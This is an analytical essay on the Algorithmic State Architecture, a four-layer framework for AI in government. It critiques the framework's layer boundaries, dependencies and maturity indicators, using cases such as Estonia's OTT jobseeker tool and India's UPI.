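# The Algorithmic State Architecture: Zeynep Engin's layered framework for AI in government

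## What the framework is and what problem it addresses

The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA) is a conceptual framework for analysing and planning the use of artificial intelligence in government. Engin, Crowcroft and colleagues (2025), in *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)*, sort the digital machinery of a state into four layers and argue that each depends on the others. From the bottom up, the layers are:

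- Digital public infrastructure (DPI): shared systems such as digital identity, payments and data exchange, on which many services rest.
- Data for policy (DfP): the collection and analysis of data to inform, carry out and evaluate policy.
- Algorithmic government (AG): algorithms and AI that support or automate official decisions, under human oversight.
- GovTech: the digital products and services that people actually use, which governments build together with private firms.

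GovTech is short for "government technology", not "governance". The Algorithmic State Architecture has no separate governance layer because each of its four layers is meant to include rules and oversight.

Suppose a woman claims housing benefit. She proves who she is with a state digital identity, and the benefits office fetches her income from the tax authority; both steps use digital public infrastructure. Analysts in the ministry study rents and past claims to see where need is growing, which is data for policy. A program then checks her claim against the rules and passes doubtful cases to an official, which is algorithmic government. She sees only the app, which is GovTech. If the tax records are a year out of date, the program will get her claim wrong, even if the program and the app are well made.

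Much of the trouble in such a chain arises where systems connect, and people discussing it use four computing terms. An interface is the agreed way in which one system exchanges data with another. Between two programs it is usually an API (application programming interface), a defined set of requests that a program will accept. For example, the benefits system sends a taxpayer number and a year, and the tax system returns an income figure. Neither depends on how the other works inside. Interoperability is the ability of systems to exchange data and use it correctly. If the tax authority counts income by the year and the benefits office counts it by the month, the API can work perfectly and still return a figure the office can't use. A legacy system is an old computer system still in use that is costly to maintain or hard to connect to others. It may have no API, in which case staff retype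 figures from one screen into another, or programmers write a one-off link that breaks when either system changes.

The idea of layers also comes from computing. Engin and her co-authors name the OSI model as their main inspiration. This standard model divides communication between computers into seven layers, from the physical signal up to the application. Each layer uses the one below it through a defined interface, so engineers can replace one without redesigning the rest. A state is harder to divide this way, and Engin and her co-authors concede that real systems often cut across the layers.

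### Authors and origins

According to the paper's statement of credits, Zeynep Engin led the conception, the formal analysis and the first draft. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute, supported the methodology and helped review and edit the paper. David Hand, a statistician in the mathematics department of Imperial College London, and Philip Treleaven, a computer scientist at University College London (UCL), also reviewed and edited it. None of the four lists a post in public administration, law or political science, although a good part of the argument criticizes public administration scholarship.

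Engin lists two affiliations, UCL's computer science department and Data for Policy, an organisation that shares its name with the framework's second layer. According to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr Zeynep Engin* profile, she founded both Data for Policy, which has built an international community around data and AI in public decisions since 2015, and the journal *Data & Policy*.

The third layer, Algorithmic Government, also has roots in earlier work. In 2019 Engin and Treleaven published "Algorithmic Government" in *The Computer Journal*, an article on automating public services and helping civil servants to use data science. The phrase covered the whole subject then, but in 2025 it names one of four layers, above the infrastructure and data that automation needs and below the services that people use. A 2022 essay by Engin forms part of the link between the article and ASA.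 It is one of the sources for ASA's distinction between governing *through* algorithms (as tools), *by* them (when they make much of the decision), *with* them (in partnership) and the governance *of* algorithms themselves. ASA therefore seems to join two lines of work that Engin had pursued for years, adding infrastructure beneath them and GovTech above.

Engin and colleagues posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 11 March 2025, replaced it two days later, and posted the current third version on 8 July 2025. All four authors also co-wrote a later paper, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, which returns to the layered view. Its July 2026 reference list still cites the ASA paper as a preprint but gives journal details for two other recent papers by Engin.

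### Four gaps

Engin and colleagues criticise scholars and governments for handling the four elements separately. Researchers study digital public infrastructure in terms of platforms and digital commons, data for policy in terms of evidence, algorithmic government in terms of automation and AI oversight, and GovTech in terms of innovation and digital service delivery. Engin and colleagues say governments repeat this split by running separate programmes under separate rules, and they divide the problem into four gaps.

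The first problem that The Algorithmic State Architecture identifies is fragmentation, which it links to several practical harms. Debates about algorithmic decisions overlook the infrastructure that makes those decisions possible. No one is accountable for a decision from start to finish. Money goes into advanced tools built on weak foundations, and bad data limits what even a very good model can do.

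This diagnosis is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The paper cites a few works for each field and does not measure how often the fields draw on one another. Its bibliography includes a 2024 paper by Nagar and Eaves on how AI and digital public infrastructure interact, and a 2023 article by Straub, Morgan and Bright that offers a "unified framework" for AI in government. Neither joins all four elements, so ASA keeps some claim to novelty, but both cross the lines between fields, which are less separate than the diagnosis suggests. The paper also blames silos for failures ranging from the 2008 financial crisis to government IT projects, without examining any of them in detail.

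The Algorithmic State Architecture argues that design choices are already governance choices, and that people who treat them as separate jobs end up with a sound system that nobody can govern, or with good rules and no way to apply them. Suppose a department buys a tool that scores benefit claims for fraud risk. It may pass every technical test and still fail in use because no one settled who can overrule it. Or a rule may entitle every claimant to an explanation, but officials can't give one if the system keeps no record of how it reached a score.

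"The Algorithmic State Architecture" also criticizes the habit of treating AI as an add-on to systems that otherwise stay as they were. Its main concern here is foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. When a department puts a chatbot on its benefits page, it changes more than the service layer. If the chatbot runs on a company's model, the department now depends on that company for something close to infrastructure. The conversations become a new source of data. And if the chatbot tells a claimant that she does not qualify, and she gives up, it has in effect made a decision. This is the strongest part of the diagnosis, but it makes it seem odd that the framework places AI companies outside the four core layers, among the external influences, and that the paper leaves their effect on the core to future research.

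The last gap concerns models that assume progress is linear. The authors argue that governments following these models miss the dependencies and feedback between elements, and end up with stalled projects or capabilities that nothing else can use.

### Are the older approaches as weak as the authors say?

The case for ASA rests partly on the failings of its predecessors. "The Algorithmic State Architecture" covers them in a single paragraph, but each predecessor deserves a fuller discussion.

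In his 2010 essay *Government as a Platform*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly argued that government should behave more like a smartphone maker, which supplies a base and lets others build the apps. He rejected the picture of government as a vending machine, where citizens put in taxes and get out services. In practice, his approach meant open data, open standards and simple systems that outsiders could extend. At Harvard in 2019, Richard Pope wrote a practical manual for the idea, centred on a network of shared APIs, common components and authoritative datasets.

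Engin and colleagues grant that this approach is technically robust but object that it puts infrastructure ahead of governance. The objection mostly holds for the 2010 essay, in which O'Reilly wrote at length about what outsiders could build but said rather little about who is accountable when it goes wrong. It fits Pope less well, since he counts accountability among the approach's aims. O'Reilly also returned to the matter in a 2013 chapter on "algorithmic regulation", where he asked regulators to fix the outcome they want, measure it in real time, let algorithms adjust, and periodically review whether the algorithms still work. Engin and colleagues cite that chapter as one source of the idea of algorithmic government, and the 2010 essay as a step towards digital public infrastructure. ASA thus builds on Government as a Platform more than it competes with it, and its main addition is the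 middle of the stack, where data turns into decisions.

Digital Era Governance came out of political science. Patrick Dunleavy, Helen Margetts and two colleagues proposed it in 2006 as the successor to New Public Management, a reform movement that had split departments into agencies, made them compete and paid them by results. Dunleavy and his colleagues expected governments to bring these divided functions back together, which they called reintegration, to organise services around people's needs instead of agencies' boundaries, and to make digital channels the normal way of working. "The Algorithmic State Architecture" credits this school for emphasising reintegration but finds that it offers only limited guidance on implementing AI.

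That criticism needs a good deal of qualification, because Dunleavy and Margetts have written about AI at length, in an article that "The Algorithmic State Architecture" cites in the same sentence as the criticism. The article, which first appeared in 2023, describes a "third wave" of Digital Era Governance that data science and AI are driving. Dunleavy and Margetts argue that agencies no longer need to fit citizens' circumstances into the few categories of a paper form, since they can store and analyse the detail. In their account, machines take over a wider range of tasks, a well-informed centre can leave delivery to local bodies, and agencies at the same level can join up their services. These claims concern how AI changes the shape of the state, which "The Algorithmic State Architecture" says current approaches largely miss when they treat AI as an add-on.

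Other researchers read the third wave in the same way. Dedyaev (2026), in *Algorithmic Governance in the United States*, takes from it the idea that AI has become a structural part of government rather than an auxiliary tool, and applies it to thirty cases of AI use by American authorities. In these cases, federal agencies mostly used AI for control, such as surveillance and enforcement, cities mostly used it to run services, and states did some of both. To sort the cases, Dedyaev had to add a separate distinction between systems that control people and systems that support them, with criteria for each. This partly supports the ASA paper, because the third wave offered a way to view the cases but no instructions for building anything.

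The criticism of Digital Era Governance is fair if "guidance" means advice on what a department should build first and how to connect it. But ASA does not get much further, because it leaves the detailed study of the interfaces between layers to later work. Dedyaev's results also suggest that it matters which level of government is using the system, which the four layers do not capture. ASA mentions scale, from the global to the individual, only as part of the surroundings of the core.

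A typical maturity model divides a government's digital development into stages. In a well-known early model, which Karen Layne and Jungwoo Lee published in 2001, a government first puts information online, then lets people complete transactions there, then links its systems with those of other levels of government, and finally links them across departments. Officials like such models because they show where a government stands and what comes next. "The Algorithmic State Architecture" argues that real development does not follow a fixed order. A country can have excellent apps that run on poor databases, and demand for the apps may lead it to repair the databases.

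This criticism of stage models is right. But one of the three works that Engin and colleagues cite as examples of the genre, a 2016 article by Gil-García, Zhang and Puron-Cid, describes its own view of smart government as "multi-dimensional" and lists dimensions rather than stages. Engin and colleagues also offer their own maturity model, which has no stages. It gives each layer separate indicators, such as API coverage for infrastructure or the quality of human supervision for algorithmic government, and a government may advance on them at different speeds. This avoids assuming that governments progress in a straight line, but the indicators have no levels, so a government can't use them to see where it stands, which is the one thing stage models did well.

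The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA) also briefly criticizes international assessments, saying that the United Nations' E-Government Survey, a World Bank toolkit and an OECD framework do not yet fully account for the particular challenges of AI. All three documents it cites date from 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. The UN's 2024 survey, which came out some months before ASA, has an addendum on AI.

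## The four layers and where their boundaries blur

Engin and colleagues judge countries layer by layer, finding a strong foundation in one and a weak middle in another. These judgments depend on clear definitions of the layers, because no one can call a country's foundation weak without knowing what belongs in it.

### Digital public infrastructure

The shared systems in this layer exist in the public interest, and both public and private services can run on them. The layer sits between physical infrastructure, such as broadband networks and data centres, and applications for particular fields, such as a benefits service. It moves information between systems and supplies basic tools that every service would otherwise have to build for itself. With a digital identity, for example, a tax office, a hospital and a bank can all check who someone is in the same way. The layer's components also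 include digital twins, which are computer models of physical things, such as bridges or power grids, kept up to date with live data.

Engin and colleagues consider this layer successful when its systems work together, cope with growing demand, resist attack and stay under the state's control. They also look for resilience to change, citing Estonia's "no legacy" approach of continually modernising systems so that none needs a complete redesign. The main constraints are old systems, the cost of upkeep, security holes and difficulty keeping control of critical parts.

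The lower edge of the digital public infrastructure layer is unclear, and not only in ASA. Rodriguez (2026), in *The Case for a Democracy Stack*, a discussion paper for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, notes that the definition is still debated. Many governments concentrate on identity, payments and secure data exchange, which she treats as a layer of software above the hardware. Others draw the line much lower. Samdub (2026), in *Why digital public infrastructures?*, compares India's approach, which is almost all software and mostly leaves aside who owns the cloud and the undersea cables, with the European Union's "EuroStack" proposals, which run from raw materials and chips up to applications. ASA is inconsistent on this point. It puts digital public infrastructure above the data centres but includes cloud infrastructure in the layer's list of components. If a government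 rents its cloud from a foreign company, it is therefore unclear whether the weakness is in this layer or below it.

### Data for policy

This layer turns records into conclusions that officials can act on. For instance, the US Census Bureau combines administrative records with machine learning to estimate population, and Cochrane has AI tools that help with its reviews of medical evidence. The components include analytical methods and data pipelines, which are programs that collect records, clean them and deliver them to analysts. Success means good coverage, sound methods, protected privacy and findings that policymakers can use. Missing data, privacy law, bias and models that nobody can interpret limit the layer.

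The prescriptive end of data for policy is hard to tell apart from the layer above it, algorithmic government. Engin and colleagues count every kind of analysis as data for policy, from descriptive ("rents rose by a tenth") to prescriptive ("inspect these landlords first"), but algorithmic government includes decision support. Estonia's unemployment insurance fund has a system called OTT that analyses more than 100,000 client records, predicts how people will fare in finding work, and helps officials decide where to step in first. ASA classes it as data for policy, although it supports decisions about individuals. ASA also classes China's City Brain systems for managing cities as data for policy and Singapore's traffic-light algorithms as algorithmic government, although City Brain adjusts traffic lights in Hangzhou.

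One could draw the line by purpose. Analysis of a whole population or a policy would count as data for policy, and analysis used to decide how to treat one person or one junction would count as algorithmic government. OTT would then move up a layer. But the definition of data for policy covers "public sector operations" as well as policy, so Engin and her co-authors would first have to narrow it.

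### Algorithmic government

This layer covers ordinary programs as well as AI agents, which pursue a goal over several steps. Its components include decision systems, tools that explain their results, and procedures for validating them. It succeeds if it improves the process without making the decisions worse, and if human supervision is real. Engin and colleagues particularly emphasize making it easy to hand unusual cases over to an official. The constraints are bias, opacity, unclear accountability and the question of how much to leave to the machine.

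ASA's definition of algorithmic government includes human oversight. Read literally, the definition excludes a benefits algorithm that nobody supervises. Yet Engin and her colleagues put India's algorithms for benefits and eligibility in this layer, and criticise them for lacking oversight. It makes more sense to treat oversight as a standard for the layer than as a condition of belonging to it.

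Engin and colleagues give examples of each of their four relations between people and algorithms. Their example of government *through* algorithms is automated tax processing, in which a program applies human-written rules to figures in a standard format. Their example of government *by* algorithms is predictive policing, in which a system plans where to send patrols and people review the plan. In government *with* algorithms, planning software models how a policy would affect a city, and human planners consider the results in their deliberations. The governance *of* algorithms includes Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which requires assessments of a system's possible effects on people's rights, and the EU's AI Act, which regulates systems according to risk.

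The governance *of* algorithms does not belong on what Engin and her co-authors call a spectrum, since they themselves describe it as a "meta-level". The other three have no clear order either. The tax program follows human rules exactly but may settle a million returns without anyone looking at one, whereas a police commander can read the patrol plan every morning and reject it. The tax program, supposedly a "tool", can therefore leave people with less say in individual cases than the patrol system, which supposedly governs. The scheme does not separate who sets the rules from who decides each case. The difference between *by* and *with* is also small, since Engin and her co-authors write that *by* systems become "active partners", and partnership is supposed to be the mark of *with*.

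### From fixed categories to sliding scales

Two months after the ASA paper, Engin (2025) argued against categories of this type in *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)*. She objected that labels such as "decision support" and "automated decision-making" hide gradual change. A credit algorithm may begin by advising a loan officer and end up deciding the standard applications alone, with no moment at which it changed category. She proposed three scales instead: who decides, how far the system runs without human intervention, and who answers for the outcome. A system can move along one without moving along the others. In her illustration, financial technology firms automate the process but leave decisions to people, while regulators delegate routine decisions to AI but control the process closely. With separate scales, no one has to decide whether the tax program or the patrol system is "more" algorithmic.

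In *Towards Adaptive Categories*, Engin and Hand (2025) used these scales to propose what they call dimensional governance. The article came out in 2026 in *Data & Policy*, where Engin is an editor-in-chief. Under the proposal, regulators would measure a system's authority, autonomy and accountability, set thresholds that trigger particular duties, and move the thresholds as evidence comes in. Categories would remain, but as cut-off points on a scale. Engin and Hand compare them to those for body mass index, which is calculated from height and weight, and where doctors treat 25 as the start of "overweight" and 30 as the start of "obese".

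In their medical example, a hospital introduces a diagnostic tool as an adviser. If clinicians hardly ever overrule it, the tool has gained authority in practice, although it is still labelled "advisory". A hospital that tracked the override rate would notice this and could tighten its oversight. But a low override rate may also mean that the tool is usually right, so someone would have to check its accuracy as well.

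Engin and Hand do not explicitly revise the scheme in ASA. They direct their argument at risk tiers, levels of autonomy and "human-in-the-loop" labels, and although they cite the ASA paper, they do not discuss its four relations. But their argument also applies to those relations. *Through*, *by* and *with* would become ranges on a scale, and a system could move gradually from one to the next without anyone relabelling it. *Of* would no longer belong in the series, because it would be the work of measuring systems and setting thresholds.

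However, they only suggest what the measurements could include, such as the share of decisions a system makes without human approval, and leave validated measures to later research. The article is a conceptual argument and presents no data. For now, a department that wants to describe its systems needs labels, and the four prepositions are a reasonable choice as long as it checks from time to time whether they still fit.

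By 2026 the vocabulary had changed again, and that year's paper by Engin and colleagues distinguishes statecraft *over* digital systems from statecraft *with* them. *With* now covers any deliberate use of algorithms as an instrument of government, so it includes the tax program and the patrol system as well as the planning software. A function can also move between the two categories. A fraud-detection system that the state buys from a company falls under *over*, and the state's task is to supervise the supplier. If the state later builds and runs its own system, the function moves to *with*, and the state must answer for decisions it now makes itself.

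### GovTech

Engin and her colleagues see GovTech's purpose as modernising government by delivering services to users and continuing to develop new ones. Its components therefore include apps such as LifeSG, which brings together Singapore's services for citizens, and procurement platforms such as Australia's BuyICT, where agencies buy technology. The layer succeeds if people adopt the services, the services work well and the collaboration produces new ones. Engin and her colleagues also borrow three criteria from Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation: trustworthiness, quality and value. The constraints include people who can't or won't use digital services, limited capacity to innovate, and suppliers with too much market power.

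ASA defines GovTech by two tests, whether private firms help build a product and whether people use it directly. An app that civil servants write in-house meets only the second, while BuyICT involves many firms but citizens never have to open it. The first test is an especially odd fit for Singapore, because the ASA paper credits its government with developing expertise internally instead of relying on companies. In 2026, Engin and colleagues called the top layer "citizen-facing services", which removes the private partner from the definition but leaves no obvious layer for BuyICT.

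### Where governance sits

ASA places its four core layers within a larger picture that also includes enabling, governance and principles layers for institutions, law and ethics. After going through their country cases, Engin and colleagues propose treating governance as part of each core layer instead of a parallel concern. For infrastructure, this means security standards and control over key systems. For data, it means designing systems to protect privacy from the start and showing how analysts reach their findings. Algorithms need limits on automation, and human oversight in proportion to the stakes. Services need to be accessible, with a clear boundary between public and private roles. Engin and colleagues do not revise the larger picture to match this proposal, and their agenda for future research still refers to the governance layer around the core.

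Governance also appears in a third place, the process layer. The paper's full name for this layer is "Algorithmic Government / Governance", and one of the layer's core functions is governing algorithmic systems. Canada's directive could therefore go in the process layer, as governance *of* algorithms, or in the surroundings, as an official rule. It could also go in every layer, since a proper assessment of a benefits algorithm has to look at its data and how claimants can appeal.

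Embedding governance is better than adding it as a separate layer on top, which would encourage departments to build first and think about rules later. If an identity system logs from its first day who looked at which record, an auditor will be able to review that access.

But when each layer governs itself, nobody clearly owns a problem that crosses layers. The housing claimant's application failed because her tax records were a year old. The infrastructure team can show that the exchange delivered the records correctly, and the team behind the algorithm can show that it applied the rules. Both teams governed their own layers well, but she still has no benefit. Embedded oversight also tends to be done by the people who run the system, whereas courts, auditors and data protection authorities are useful partly because they are outside it.

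Rodriguez instead puts governance and oversight at the bottom of her stack, with rights and values, so that choices made there shape everything above. Engin and colleagues address the gap between layers more directly in their 2026 paper, with a principle they call systemic coherence, which means that people must be able to trace accountability from the hardware to the final decision without unplanned gaps. The principle does not require a single authority, and they defend "designed separation", in which systems stay apart for good reason. For example, a law may allow an agency to use health data for one purpose only, and agencies with different legal powers can't merge those powers without a democratic mandate.

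This is a better answer than embedding alone because it provides a test for the whole chain, which is whether anyone can trace the woman's claim from start to finish. But someone has to trace it, and none of the four layers includes that job.

### Systems that fit in two layers

X-Road is Estonia's data exchange, which agencies use to request information from one another while keeping their own databases. Engin and colleagues first list it as an example of data for policy, next to the census and Cochrane's tools, and later as part of Estonia's foundational infrastructure. The second placement fits their definitions better, because they list data exchange as an infrastructure component and X-Road carries data without analysing it. Rodriguez likewise describes it as a "data highway".

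The first placing looks like a slip, but it affects the verdict that Estonia's foundation is robust. The only other system the ASA paper names in that foundation is the "data embassy", data centres in allied countries that keep services running in a crisis. If X-Road moves up to data for policy, that backup is the only evidence left for the verdict. Estonia does have other infrastructure, including its digital identity, but the verdict as written relies heavily on X-Road.

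India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) is harder to classify. It lets people send money between accounts at different banks, usually through a phone app. Engin and colleagues count it both as payment infrastructure in the foundation layer and as one of India's service innovations, where they mention its more than 10 billion transactions a month. Their other two service examples are DigiLocker, which stores official documents, and ONDC, which they describe as "open e-commerce infrastructure". Samdub lists both UPI and DigiLocker as digital public infrastructure, alongside the Aadhaar identity system.

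If all three move down to the foundation layer, India's service layer has no named example left, and "strong foundation and strong services" becomes "strong foundation". The apps that run on UPI would still count as services, but many belong to private companies and have little to do with modernising government, so paying for groceries by phone is not using GovTech as the paper defines it. UPI also fits awkwardly in the foundation layer. Samdub points out that a private organisation runs it, so a system can be public infrastructure without the state operating it.

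The British examples point in the opposite direction. GOV.UK Notify sends emails, texts and letters for public bodies, and GOV.UK Pay takes payments for them. A benefits claimant may get a text through Notify without having heard of it, because the benefits system sends the request in the background. Engin and colleagues describe both as "reusable infrastructure across departments", yet put them in the service layer, even though their own list of infrastructure components includes payment systems. Moving both to the infrastructure layer would make Britain's services look slightly weaker and its infrastructure slightly stronger. The overall verdict might still hold, because the old systems and badly connected data would remain, but it would need to say that Britain has built good shared components on top of and alongside them.

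There is a case for leaving Notify where it is, because the World Bank definition that Rodriguez uses requires reusable building blocks that serve functions "at society scale". Notify is reusable, but it serves only public bodies. UPI also reaches far more of the economy than Pay does, but neither difference explains why a payments system counts towards the foundation in India and only towards services in Britain.

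The best defence of placing one system in two layers is that layers are functions, and one system may perform several. The system that moves money through UPI is infrastructure, while the experience of paying with it is a service. This fits the computing analogy, since a single device can perform the functions of several network layers. It also justifies most of the double placements, but not X-Road's, unless someone can identify analysis that X-Road itself performs.

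However, this reply would require anyone applying the framework to split each system into its functions before judging a country, whereas the ASA paper mostly lists whole systems. They would also need a rule against counting the same success twice. One simple rule is that a function is infrastructure if other programs use it directly and a service if people do. Without such a rule, India gets credit in two layers for UPI, and the finding that its strong infrastructure made strong services possible is partly circular, because UPI counts as both.

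## How the layers are said to depend on each other

If ASA only sorted systems into four groups, a doubtful placement such as X-Road's would matter little. But Engin and colleagues also claim that the four layers work as one system, and they base advice about spending on that claim. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. What each layer can do makes things possible in the others, and also limits them.
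2. A weakness in one layer therefore spreads to the rest, which they call constraint propagation.
3. So a government needs a minimum viable capability in every layer, and should coordinate its investment across all four.

This argument is based on six design principles. Each layer should be independent enough to change without the others, though the layers still depend on one another. Influence runs both up and down the stack, and layers may mature at different speeds. The other two principles, which are political, are that technical choices are also choices about government and that the whole system must stay under democratic oversight.

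### Eight links and no clear bottom

The ASA paper lists eight links between layers, and calls four of them "adjacent" and four "non-adjacent".

| Link | What it means | Label |
|---|---|---|
| DPI → DfP | Infrastructure makes it possible to collect and process data | Adjacent |
| DfP → AG | Findings from data feed algorithmic decisions | Adjacent |
| AG → GovTech | Automated processes make services possible | Adjacent |
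| GovTech → DPI | The needs of services shape infrastructure | Adjacent |
| DPI ↔ AG | Infrastructure affects what algorithms can do | Non-adjacent |
| DfP ↔ GovTech | Services produce data, and findings shape services | Non-adjacent |
| DPI ↔ GovTech | Infrastructure enables and limits new services | Non-adjacent |
| DfP ↔ AG | Algorithms use data and produce more of it | Non-adjacent |

Four layers make six possible pairs, and the eight links cover all six, two of them twice. The adjacency labels are odd. The top and bottom layers are labelled adjacent, while data for policy and algorithmic government, which are neighbours, are also labelled non-adjacent. If each direction is counted separately, there are twelve possible arrows, and the table has ten. Engin and her co-authors add an eleventh elsewhere, writing that the use of services helps to improve processes.

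Links like these can't put the layers in order, because the four "adjacent" links form a ring that could start anywhere. It is still reasonable to put digital public infrastructure at the bottom, because other layers often need it when it doesn't need them. A state can run a digital identity system without a benefits app, but the app is of little use if it can't check who anyone is. The list of links doesn't show which needs are one-sided, so this argument for the stack has to come from outside it.

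### One tool through all four layers

Estonia's OTT, the tool that predicts how jobseekers will fare, is a useful test of the links between layers because its operators and auditors have described it in some detail. Before 2020, according to the OECD's *OTT2* (2026), counsellors at the Unemployment Insurance Fund used rules of thumb and reviewed about 45 indicators by hand, from work history to health and local jobs. They found it hard to review them consistently.

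OTT starts with data exchange, combining the Fund's own records with data from other public registers. The Fund's main sources are the population register, a social services register and tax data, according to *Labour & social affairs*, a page of X-Road traffic data from Nortal, one of the companies that built OTT.

OTT then makes the prediction. Leinuste (2021), in *Decision support tool "OTT" for employment counsellors in the Estonian PES*, describes it as a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees, each of which sorts people by a series of simple questions. In her example, OTT gives a newly registered jobseeker a 36% chance of finding work, which it rates as "very low", and an 18% chance of later becoming unemployed again. The counsellor also sees the main factors behind these figures.

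A counsellor then decides how often to contact the client, whether to meet online, by phone or in person, and whether to offer extra help. Some counsellors have up to 320 clients and about 20 minutes for each, so it helps to know which clients may need more attention. The client sees only the resulting service. Counsellors must also give feedback on OTT's assessment, which they can do until the client's 65th day of registration. This feedback sends some information back towards the data.

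If X-Road failed for a week, most existing clients under the original OTT would notice nothing, because the Fund has its own records and OTT assessed people only once, when they registered. The newer version, OTT2, updates its assessments as people finish training or miss an activity, so it might show outdated assessments during the outage. An error in a register could do more harm than the outage, because the model would still produce a number and the counsellor would have no particular reason to doubt it.

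In practice, predictions have not always informed decisions. The OECD reports that newer staff were more likely than experienced colleagues to use the original OTT, and attributes this to a lack of trust in tools that developers build without counsellors. The Fund's seminars, which began six months after the launch, also showed that counsellors had what Leinuste called "patchy" knowledge of OTT. Those who ignored the score presumably counselled people much as before, so they could still provide the service, but without the benefit of the prediction.

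It would be different if a counsellor correctly saw that a client needed a language course but the Fund had no places on one. Good data and a good decision would then not help the client, because neither can substitute for the course.

The links vary in strength, depending mostly on whether something else can do the missing part's job. Engin and her co-authors don't distinguish strong links from weak ones. They are right that weaknesses spread, but a minister can't tell from this which weakness will stop a service and which will only make it somewhat worse.

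A link can also grow stronger over time. In 2021 Leinuste stressed that the Fund would not make any decision based on the model's output alone. In a pilot that began in April 2026, counselling is no longer mandatory for the roughly 20% of new jobseekers whom OTT2 rates as lowest-risk. This seems a sensible use of counsellors' time, but it removes a person who might have noticed a mistake. The Fund expects accuracy above 98%, up from more than 95% for the original. But overall accuracy doesn't show how many errors affect the people who lose their counsellor, for whom errors matter most.

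One layer may also correct another's errors, though the evidence for this is less reassuring. The Gender Equality and Equal Treatment Commissioner's Office of Estonia (2024) and its partners examined OTT in their *Report on Auditing Discrimination and Bias within Estonian Public Sector ADM Systems* (ADM stands for automated decision-making). They found no specific tools for detecting bias in OTT, although the Fund's AI tools use data such as gender, education and health restrictions. OTT's owner responded that a human makes the final decision. Estonia's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, however, had told Tech Monitor that the tool reduces bias in how officials see applicants. The counsellor and the tool are therefore each supposed to correct the other. Each may catch different errors, but experts also told the auditors that OTT had been more precise than counsellors in some comparisons, which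 makes it doubtful that counsellors can reliably spot its mistakes.

### Layers or modules?

ASA's layers are supposed to be both independent and dependent on each other. Layers in computer networks can be both because of what engineers call information hiding, which the legal scholar Christopher Yoo lists among the central features of layered networks. An email program depends on other layers to deliver its message, but it works the same way whether the message travels by cable or radio.

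Governments often do need to know the method. Nothing in the format showed that the housing benefit program's tax figure was a year old. One remedy is to send the date and source up to the official who decides, but the upper layers then depend on some details of how the lower ones work. Engin and colleagues expect such "layer violations" and want ASA to balance separation against flexibility, but they don't say how to tell a useful violation from a careless one.

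One of them, Crowcroft, had run into the problem more than thirty years before. In *Is Layering Harmful?*, Crowcroft, Wakeman and colleagues (1992) timed calls from one computer to another while increasing the amount of data in each call. At around 4,000 bytes the calls took about ten times as long, and some 1,000 bytes later they sped up again. The cause lay at the boundary between layers of software. A program handed over its data in blocks of 4,000 bytes, but the connection had room for 4,096, so the first 96 bytes of the next block went out as a tiny packet. The sender's rule was to hold back the remaining bytes until the receiver acknowledged that packet, while the receiver's rule was to delay acknowledgements because more data was probably on its way. Each rule was reasonable, but together they made both computers wait. The researchers removed the delay by changing the code at the boundary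 to wait for enough space before passing data on.

Crowcroft and his co-authors concluded from this small fault that layers help manage complexity, but that engineers who build real systems in layers hide details, such as the size of a block, from the parts that need them. They recommended designing the whole path around what the application requires, with control information travelling both up and down. This is closer to ASA's principle of two-way feedback than to its picture of a stack. The ASA paper doesn't cite the article.

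Network researchers were still arguing about layering in 2008, in the mailing-list exchange *Layering vs. modularization*. S. Keshav called layering a "not very good" kind of modular design, because it requires a hierarchy and a single path through the parts. John Day, whose book Engin and her co-authors cite for the OSI model, replied that only badly made layers, such as those of the Internet and OSI itself, cause trouble. Joe Touch agreed with Day but complained that people concentrate on the layers and ignore the "glue" between them.

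ASA's four parts fit Keshav's description of modules, since they connect in every combination and no single path runs through them. Calling them layers does little harm in describing or comparing governments. A page on Crowcroft's website, *OSI – a critique*, calls the OSI model "a major success" as a reference for comparing systems, whatever the faults of the products based on it. Engin and her co-authors also want ASA to be used for planning, where the label matters more because a government shouldn't base the order of its projects on the diagram.

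### How much is enough?

To help governments find weak layers, Engin and her co-authors give three indicators for each:

- Digital public infrastructure: reliability, API coverage and security.
- Data for policy: the quality of the data, the sophistication of the analysis, and how far officials use the findings.
- Algorithmic government: the extent of automation, the quality of decisions, and how well human supervision works.
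- GovTech: the range of digital services, user satisfaction and innovation.

Indicators for the same layer can conflict. For example, ending mandatory counselling for a fifth of new jobseekers probably increases the extent of automation and reduces the amount of human supervision, and the model provides no way to determine whether algorithmic government has matured as a result.

Engin and her co-authors also describe four paths for building the layers. Estonia worked bottom-up, starting with infrastructure, which they consider sustainable but possibly slow. Britain's Government Digital Service worked top-down, improving visible services first and risking "technical debt", meaning shortcuts that make later changes expensive. Singapore took a hybrid path, developing several layers at once under strong coordination. On the opportunistic path, for which they give no example, each part of government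 builds what it needs at the time. The top-down path fits badly with the requirement for a minimum in every layer, because it may leave a government with a poor foundation for years.

The minimum also needs a rule for combining the layers. Suppose a country scores 4 out of 5 for infrastructure, 1 for data, 1 for algorithms and 4 for services (these numbers are invented). If the weakest layer limits everything, the country's overall score is 1. If strong layers make up for weak ones, the average of 2.5 is a better guide. A second country with scores of 3, 2, 2 and 3 has the same average, but its overall score is higher, at 2, if the weakest layer sets the limit.

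If the first country raises its data score from 1 to 2, the average goes up to 2.75, but the weakest-link score stays at 1 until the algorithms improve too. The case for coordinated investment is much stronger if something like the weakest-link rule holds, but Engin and colleagues give neither a rule nor a threshold. They also write that India gets significant value from strong outer layers despite a weak middle, which a strict weakest-link rule would seem to exclude.

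It would be better to set a separate minimum for each service. An app that stores official documents needs a reliable identity system and very little prediction, so a poor data layer hardly affects it. An automated benefit decision needs accurate records, a sound algorithm and a way to appeal, and failing at any one of these may ruin it. The advice is reasonable as a checklist, but no one can test it without a threshold, because one can explain any failed project by saying that some layer was below the minimum, and any successful one by saying that all four were above it.

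### Can AI get around a weak foundation?

Technology can also work around some weaknesses, which limits how far they spread. An AI agent can now open an old program, read the screen and type into it, so a missing API is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Some AI tools need little from the foundation. Engin and her co-authors mention three from the British government: Consult, which processes responses to public consultations, and Lex and Parlex, which help officials explore legislation and follow developments in Parliament. All three work mainly on text that already exists, and Britain built them while many of its older systems remained badly connected.

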